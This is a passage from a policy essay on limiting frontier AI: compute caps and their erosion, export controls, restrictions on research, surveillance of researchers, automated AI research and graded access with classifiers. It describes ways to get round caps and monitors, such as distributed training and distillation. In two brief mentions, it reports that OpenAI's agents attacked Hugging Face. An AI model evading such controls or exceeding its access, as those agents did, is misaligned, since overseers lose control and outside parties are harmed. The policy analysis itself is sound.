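One plan that Barnett and colleagues describe would halt production of new AI chips worldwide. Rival countries could verify the halt by monitoring a few dozen factories, without inspecting anyone's data centres. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so an early halt would prevent most of that growth. They suggest a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research. That seems optimistic, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have.

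### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, a training run of 10^24 operations next year will produce a model as good as one that would take 3 × 10^24 today. After t years of r-fold annual progress, a fixed cap permits r^t times as much "effective compute" as it did at first. This multiple reaches ten after log 10 ÷ log r years.

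| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a fixed cap permits ten times the effective compute | Hardware needed after three years to match a run of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | About 36 chips for a month |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4 or 5 chips for a month |
| 16-fold | 10 months | One chip for a week |
| 60-fold | 7 months | One chip for about three hours |

The threefold rate used by Scher and colleagues comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a margin of error of 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also cites later work by Ho and by Scher and gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold, which includes the 6-fold and 16-fold rates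 in the table.

The estimates vary so much partly because "the same ability" can mean different things. A measure based on predicting text misses much of what a model gains from later training on programming and reasoning. A measure based on test scores includes those gains, but scores also rise when developers train on material that resembles the test. Rates also tend to look faster for followers, who can use the leaders' published methods and the output of their models. The broader measures are probably more relevant to a compute cap, because its effect depends on the best model anyone can build below the limit by any method.

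The fastest rates seem unlikely to last for three years. A cap might also slow progress, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale. But companies that couldn't use more compute would have a much stronger reason to use it efficiently. Progress is also uneven. According to Ho and colleagues, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of threefold annual progress.

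A regulator can respond by lowering the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could do so whenever a new model used less compute to match an older one's results on a broad set of tests. The treaty's technical body could immediately lower a limit for 30 days and then ask the Executive Council to confirm it. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary no such power.

But each reduction brings smaller clusters and more people under supervision. After about 3.7 years at the threefold rate, 16 chips, which the treaty leaves unregistered, could do in a month what 1,000 chips do today. Eventually a regulator would have to monitor gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods.

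### Getting round a training cap

Even without better training methods, developers could get more out of a model below the cap.

Under a cap on training compute, companies could still get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. "Reasoning" models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better the more steps they take. The computing power this uses, called inference-time compute, doesn't count towards a training cap because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Barnett points out that if a model needs a lot of inference-time compute to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and monitors would already be watching those. The monitors would then have to check what companies used their finished models for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether they were training new ones.

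Developers can also improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large R1 model, to improve several small models. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters then did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training that model on them once took about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of what the treaty would allow without permission. Because distillation needs a stronger model, it is more useful for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them. But if a cap left powerful models in use, developers could still use their answers to train smaller ones.

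A third possibility is to spread one training run over many sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips, 1,600 in all, could perform 10^24 operations in 18 days if the slow connections between groups didn't delay the work. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford. The treaty would still forbid this, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but the chips would be hard to find.

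Spreading out a training run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the required connection speed about a hundredfold with similar results, and they doubt that limits on connections will be useful for long. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an unregistered cluster, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

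### What export controls have done

The United States has limited China's access to computing power since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. The rules were meant to preserve an American lead, and they don't stop anyone in the United States from training a larger model. But they are the best real-world test of whether a government can hold back AI by controlling chips.

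Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections to other chips. The United States banned its export a year later. The slower connections made it harder for DeepSeek to train its V3 model but did not prevent it. DeepSeek's technical report says that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, and describes how its engineers reduced the delays from the slow connections. Training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues count V3 among the models near the state of the art in August 2025.

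Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. A company with 100,000 of these chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. The smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, but the wide range of the estimate shows how little outsiders know about where they are. A treaty that required China to register its chips would therefore start with incomplete records.

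The controls seem to have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Some of that lag may be due to the controls, but American companies also started earlier and had more capital, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips. The controls have probably limited how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. Those companies have still produced very capable models, and the controls may have pushed them to develop more efficient methods and Chinese-made chips.

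American policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China. A government that wanted to limit AI capabilities by restricting chips would have to spend years resisting commercial pressure to allow such sales.

### The data-centre moratorium

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to limit computing power by stopping the construction of data centers. They announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Sanders's office described it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports nine co-sponsors, all Democrats. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders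 push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report from March, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

According to *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, the moratorium would cover new and upgraded facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any that can draw more than 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling or high-performance server racks. An H100 chip uses 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling need another 700 watts per chip, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 chips. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations, the Sanders–Casar threshold, in about 20 days.

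The moratorium would limit the growth of America's total computing power, but not how much of it companies could use to train any one model. Companies could keep training in their existing data centres and move chips from serving customers to training. The ban on upgrades might stop them from installing faster chips, depending on how courts interpret "upgrade". Algorithmic progress would let them build more capable models every year on the same hardware.

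Companies could also try to build abroad. The bill would make that difficult by forbidding exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without comparable laws to protect people from AI, workers from its effects and the environment from data centres. Hardly any country would qualify, so the ban would be much broader than the existing one. It would hurt American allies as well as China, and give them all a reason to buy chips elsewhere.

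The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that expressly ended it. That law would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public and keep data centres from raising electricity bills. It would also have to require union labour and end public subsidies. Some of these conditions have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, so Congress could agree on how to test models for hacking and still be unable to lift the moratorium because it disagreed about wages on building sites. Combining these conditions may win the bill more supporters, including the many voters who dislike data centres for local reasons, but it makes the bill a poor way to control what AI can do.

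### Whether governments could lose the ability to intervene

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues in his August 2026 paper that governments may find it impossible to restrain AI later, even if they all want to, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few can run it. Before a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch some large data centres, but afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

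Deleting the model would not solve this, because a company that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government. Developers make many copies during training, and the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

He sorts the developments that would weaken governments' control by how easily they could be reversed. Engineers could fix a flaw that let someone deceive the monitors in a data centre. Chips would be difficult to recover once they had spread to many owners and countries. It would be almost impossible to make researchers forget a more efficient training method or to recall a dangerous model after its release. He adds that people who depend on AI at work, and companies that have grown rich from it, would also make restraint politically harder.

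Barnett thinks nobody can know when it will be too late, so he recommends acting early, with measures that he expects to cost fairly little now and that would not stop anyone from training a model. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location in order to work, keep chipmaking in a few countries, and pay for research into monitoring. They would also make developers report what their models can do.

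An unknown deadline is a weak argument for a halt, since it could justify one at any time, including ten years ago. It is a better argument for precautions with few drawbacks, such as a register of chips, which would be useful under almost any policy, including one aimed only at catching smugglers. Some of Barnett's other proposals would have bigger drawbacks than he acknowledges. He would discourage sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make the chips easier to track, but it would also give a few companies more power over who can do AI research.

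A cap on training compute may no longer be enough to limit AI's hacking abilities, because GPT-6 Astra already exists. A cap could still prevent a more capable successor. To contain Astra, OpenAI has to keep its parameters from being stolen and control who can use its most dangerous abilities.

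## Can AI research itself be restricted?

Because better training methods gradually undo a compute cap, Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft treaty of November 2025 therefore bans certain research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it partly because somebody might find a completely different approach to AI that needs very few chips, leaving inspectors with few to count.

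### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model outside monitored data centres, for example on small groups of chips in many places;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A "Research Controls" division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

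Each member country would have a representative in the division, but the United States and China would have final authority through the treaty's Executive Council. As with the compute limits, the technical body could move the boundary immediately in an emergency and seek the council's approval afterwards. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or change the boundary, but Article VIII gives them no right to appeal to a court.

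If a university team found a way to halve the compute needed to train a language model, Article VIII would clearly cover the discovery, and the team would have to report it through a secure channel. But the text applies only to methods that reduce compute "dramatically", and most improvements are small. Fourteen improvements that each save 5% would together cut the compute by slightly more than half. Allowing these small improvements would permit much of the progress the ban is meant to stop, but prohibiting them would extend the ban to a great deal of ordinary engineering.

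Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. The exemption protects this project unless its engineers invent a method that also works in other fields. In 2015, researchers at the University of Freiburg designed a network called U-Net to pick out cells and other structures in biomedical images. Developers later used the same design in Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. A classifier in 2015 would probably have approved U-Net as a medical tool, and by the time its wider use became clear, the paper was public. The treaty would partly address this problem by restricting training runs above 10^22 operations to methods on an approved list. The hospital could try its new design in a small model but would need the division's approval to use it in a larger one.

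Safety research is the hardest case because it can also make AI more capable. In 2022, OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that had come partly from alignment research. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method made the model better at doing what users wanted, which is a safety goal, and also much more useful. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so the division would have to either prohibit such a study and lose what researchers might learn from it, or allow it under supervision and accept some gain in AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence, so prohibiting too many of these studies could prolong the treaty.

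### Halts in biology

Biologists have halted their own research before. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or a new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They kept a few prohibitions, including one on cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

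Researchers appear to have observed the halt, which lasted about seven months. Nobody can say how much research it delayed, since there was no comparable group of biologists who had not received the request. The researchers had good reasons to comply, because they would have been the first people infected and many depended on public grants. AI researchers face no such danger in the laboratory and may own shares that rise in value when the research succeeds.

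In Cambridge, Massachusetts, people outside the profession decided whether recombinant DNA research could proceed. When Harvard planned a laboratory for this work in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. The city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. They questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law the next month.

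The restrictions delayed some experiments by roughly half a year. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the field away, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies in any case. The board showed that ordinary residents could reach a sensible decision on a technical subject fairly quickly. Their task was simpler than the one the treaty would involve, because they had to decide how to contain an organism in a building and did not have to predict what other scientists might do with the results.

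### The pause on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people most makes a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to study how this might happen in nature. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in mammals. It also asked privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily.

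The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH later exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempted projects aimed to infect mice with MERS so that researchers could test treatments. Nearly half of the projects that officials stopped were therefore ones they wanted to continue. Twenty-one projects are too few to reliably estimate the effect on virology as a whole.

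The government ended the pause in 2017 and began requiring a special review before it funded such experiments. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The restricted research was hard to define even in a field with few laboratories and recognisable viruses, and Article VIII would need definitions for most of machine learning.

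### What funding limits and security rules cost

The best evidence on the effect of a research restriction comes from stem cell research. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use new lines with private money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect using difference-in-differences.

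The study started with important stem-cell papers published before the restriction and traced every later paper that cited them. It did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, which was a new field at about the same time and which the restriction did not affect. Growth in RNA interference research shows roughly how stem-cell research would have grown without the restriction. To use invented numbers, suppose American papers citing each group stood at 100 a year before the restriction, then rose to 200 for RNA interference but only to 125 for stem cells. The shortfall would be 75 out of an expected 200, or 37.5%. The study also compared American scientists with those in other countries.

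The shortfall in American stem-cell research was 35% to 40%. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and American output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely. After interviewing scientists, Furman and colleagues concluded that these universities had found other sources of money. Researchers who worked with foreign partners also lost less than those who did not. A boom in research on RNA interference, one of the comparison groups, could make the shortfall look larger than it was, but Furman and colleagues also tried others.

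A limit on federal funding would have even less effect on frontier AI, because the leading companies pay for their own research. The stem-cell policy most hurt the scientists with the fewest alternatives. A similar policy on AI would mainly hurt universities, which publish their work and already have far less computing power than the companies.

The rules on dangerous pathogens are closer to a licence. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress passed two laws tightening control over listed pathogens and toxins. The resulting regulations govern who may possess, use and transfer them, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains.

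A 2010 study by Dias and others compared research on two of the listed pathogens with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security* gives the average number of papers for each million dollars of funding:

| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
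| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If costs would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules may not have caused all of it. *Pathogen Security* points out that the study did not consider changes in the kind of research or in the price of laboratory animals. The government also spent heavily on these subjects after 2001, and new laboratories cost a lot before they produce any papers. The total number of papers on the two pathogens still rose, so strict security seems compatible with a growing field if someone is willing to pay much more for each result.

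### Secrecy in physics and in wartime patents

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the effort collapsed. In 1940 American physicists set up a more successful system, in which a committee reviewed sensitive papers and held them back. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading names in the field had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, it would be just as easy to notice.

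During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, especially in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The applicants could not publish the inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders in late 1945. The economist Daniel Gross, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), compared the fields that received many orders with those that received few. He found that inventors moved their patenting away from the most affected fields, and that the change lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to turn the hidden inventions into products and reduced later inventions based on them. But it seems to have kept the technology out of public view.

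Frontier AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so an order not to publish would change little for them. They could still use those methods to build more capable models. Scher and colleagues note that a 1951 law also lets agencies forbid inventors from using an invention. A government that wanted to stop AI progress would need this power, because preventing publication would mainly slow down competitors and outside critics.

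### Why AI is harder to restrict

Controls on biological research have mostly restricted physical materials. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observes that before 2001, proposals to prevent the misuse of biology focused on the movement of pathogens and access to them, and seldom on knowledge. A laboratory can't study Ebola without the virus. AI research needs no material of this kind, and a better training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can email or remember.

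AI research needs computers, but often not many. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For about half of those methods, the original researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The treaty would leave groups of up to 16 such chips unregistered, so inspectors would have no routine way to see this work. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

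Large experiments are easier to find than small ones, and they matter because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one. A secret group might discover a promising method on eight chips but need thousands to test whether it works in a large model, and thousands more to benefit from it. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code of training runs in monitored data centres and look for unapproved methods. This would stop people from using such methods on the largest computers, though not from inventing them. Code review is also much less intrusive than watching researchers, and it seems the most likely of the treaty's research rules to work. However, inspectors would miss a method good enough to produce a dangerous model on a few chips, because nobody would need to run it in a monitored data centre.

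### Are papers and code protected speech?

Article VIII would forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research. In the United States, this conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops someone before they publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. A treaty would not remove the conflict, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

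Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out without government documents. People call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article, based on public sources and interviews, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

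The case supports arguments both for and against restricting AI research. A judge accepted that some technical knowledge is dangerous enough to suppress, and a legislature could argue that the same applies to instructions for building superintelligence. But the weapon in that case had already been tested and nobody doubted its effects, while the danger from a better training method is far more speculative. The order also failed within months, even though documents then had to be copied on paper and were harder to spread than they are now.

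Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, is a better parallel for AI because it is software with many peaceful uses. Until 1996 the US government classified most encryption software as a military item, so people needed a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. When officials told him that he would need a licence, partly because putting the code on the internet counted as export, he sued.

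In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, by a 2–1 vote, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it decided to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the larger panel could decide the case. Bernstein's victory is therefore less complete than people often suggest. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government can regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough interest.

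The next year the Second Circuit, another appeals court, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as a limit on what the program did. A government could use this reasoning to restrict code that trains dangerous models. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a paper that explains the training method in words and equations, because a paper has no effect until a reader understands it and acts on it. A model's parameters are probably easier to regulate than source code, since nobody can learn ideas by reading billions of numbers.

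Experiments have much less protection than publications. A law against running certain training methods on large computers would regulate conduct, as a law against unlicensed work with smallpox does. The government can also require secrecy as a condition of access. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. Staff who joined a government AI project could sign a similar agreement. An independent researcher who had signed nothing could still publish, and the United States would probably have to either allow it and break Article VIII or try to stop it and lose in its own courts.

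The encryption rules also left a lasting security weakness. To satisfy them, companies built weak "export" versions of their encryption into software for foreign customers. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules, security researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak version. Strong encryption had meanwhile spread around the world, partly because its supporters printed source code in books, which could be exported legally, and scanned the pages abroad.

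### Watching the researchers

If governments ban some research, they will want to know whether people are doing it in secret. The number of people to watch could be fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The treaty would allow regular interviews with researchers who had worked on restricted or closely related topics, and would let inspectors track where they worked. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, including in each other's countries, and the researcher's own government could observe to prevent misconduct.

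Some proposals involve far more surveillance than this. The one by Barnett and colleagues includes tracking key researchers' locations and monitoring their computers. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to gain confidence that nobody is breaking the rules. They include software that reports what employees do on their work devices, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, lie detectors, and sting operations in which an undercover agent offers a researcher illegal work. Intelligence agencies could also question people close to a researcher.

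Screening AI researchers with lie detectors could produce far more false accusations than correct ones. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, imagined testing 10,000 employees of whom 10 were spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Among 5,000 AI researchers with five secret violators, the same accuracy would catch four violators and flag about 800 innocent people. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Those investigations would disrupt the lives of about 200 innocent people for every violator caught.

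Suspicion can also drive researchers away. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's "China Initiative" investigated many academics in its search for economic espionage and undisclosed links to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China, and a treaty built on interviews and tracking would give them similar reasons to leave. If they moved to a country that had not joined, the treaty would lose the people it most needed to keep.

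In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to continue, and that this could do more damage than open development. His argument about controls on models also applies to controls on people. Officials who can read the files of every leading AI researcher will learn about political views and trade secrets as well as banned experiments. Scher himself warns that bad actors could use the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

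Less intrusive methods might achieve much of the same result. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to detect a secret project, and suggests paying them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which is cheap if the danger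 is anything like what the treaty's supporters believe.

Most people would also obey a ban without being watched. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth would take 10 to 100 years. It would probably slow less, because the people who continued would include some of the most determined and able. The guess also assumes that research depends on human effort.

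### When AI systems do the research

That assumption is becoming less reliable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its contributors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies any restrictions would affect.

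Whether automated research speeds up or fades depends largely on a number, r. Suppose that each time the total research effort so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and more efficient software allows proportionally more automated researchers to work on them. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before:

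| Value of r | Time needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited. Experiments also need chips, and if better models require proportionally larger experiments, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. In that case, limiting chips would restrain automated research too. If small experiments are enough, a government would have to restrict the research directly.

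Automation makes restrictions on AI research easier to monitor, because the research would run on the computers of a few companies, which already record much of what their systems do. Inspectors could read an AI agent's logs without intruding on anyone's private life, and Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. The logs would still contain employees' instructions and the company's secrets. Automated checks could keep most of this from human inspectors, if both the company and the inspectors trusted the software.

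Several proposals since 2025 would restrict automated AI research. Barnett and colleagues suggest adding a ban on AI research to a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. They see no technical obstacle, but the developer writes the specification and can train a second version of the model without the ban, so this would mostly restrict customers. Scher suggests screening every request made to models, or letting chips run only approved models. He also raises the possibility of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, so that the model never becomes good enough at AI research. This would also make the model worse at general programming, so developers would fiercely resist it.

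Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider less drastic measures. Companies would report how much of their research AI systems do and how fast their models are improving. Outside evaluators might test a system before the company used it internally. Governments could require safeguards before a company expanded its automated research, and could limit how fast capabilities increase. Data-centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without switching off everything else. Some work would have to take place on isolated networks, so that the agents could not leak a model's parameters or reach the internet. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face from a properly isolated network. Isolation would slow some research, since agents could not look things up online, but it would also protect the company's secrets.

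A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would be difficult to enforce with today's tests. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranges from 5 to 40 hours, a span of three doublings. If a law allowed one doubling every six months, a test this imprecise could not show whether a company had obeyed it. Regulators could enforce Amodei's suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days between generations by checking dates instead of measuring capabilities. It would allow at most four to six generations of models a year, however fast the systems worked. But the government would have to define carefully what counts as a new model, or a company could avoid the waiting period by making hundreds of small changes to an old one.

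Any of these rules would also need a definition of AI research. An agent that repairs a slow program for loading data is doing routine maintenance, but it may also make training cheaper. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. A regulator with those figures could limit the last category without judging whether each task counts as AI research. The limit would be crude, and companies would try to classify research agents as something else. But auditors have more experience with false accounts than with predicting which code will lead to superintelligence.

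Governments could abuse control over a few companies' computers more easily than control over thousands of people, since one order might stop all the research at a company. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every developer except a favoured one. A public, uniform limit such as the waiting period is harder to abuse in this way than a power to pause individual research jobs.

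Restricting the largest AI companies would cover most automated research, at least until better methods made small clusters much more productive. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A thief who copied such a system could run only a tiny fraction of that workforce on a few chips. Rules for a few companies would still miss copies that had left their computers, and Barnett expects limits on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can do their work.

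## Who should have access to the most dangerous capabilities?

GPT-6 Astra can already hack, so limits on training and research come too late to prevent that ability, but OpenAI can still decide who uses it. Under graded access, a company gives users different parts of a model's abilities according to who they are and what they need. For example, it can sell a model's programming skill to everyone and reserve its hacking skill for people who defend networks.

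### How graded access works

The company keeps the model's parameters on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers without ever holding a copy. The company can therefore check each request and close the account of anyone who misuses the model. It can also train the model to refuse some requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

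Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests about software security come from criminals. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests will turn away about 10,000 innocent ones. If the company widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99 but wrongly blocks 5%, it will turn away about 40,000 more innocent requests to stop four more criminal ones.

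Identity checks can reduce the number of legitimate requests that safeguards block. A request for a working attack is much less worrying from a bank's security team than from an anonymous account, so the company can relax its safeguards for customers it has vetted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Other users may lose little outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that a later version of Mythos scored 75.3% on a set of scientific research tasks, against 74.6% for its public counterpart, and attributes the difference to the safeguards.

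An employee of a vetted company can still misuse its access, and checking users doesn't protect against stolen parameters or, as with Hugging Face, a developer's own agents.

### Project Glasswing

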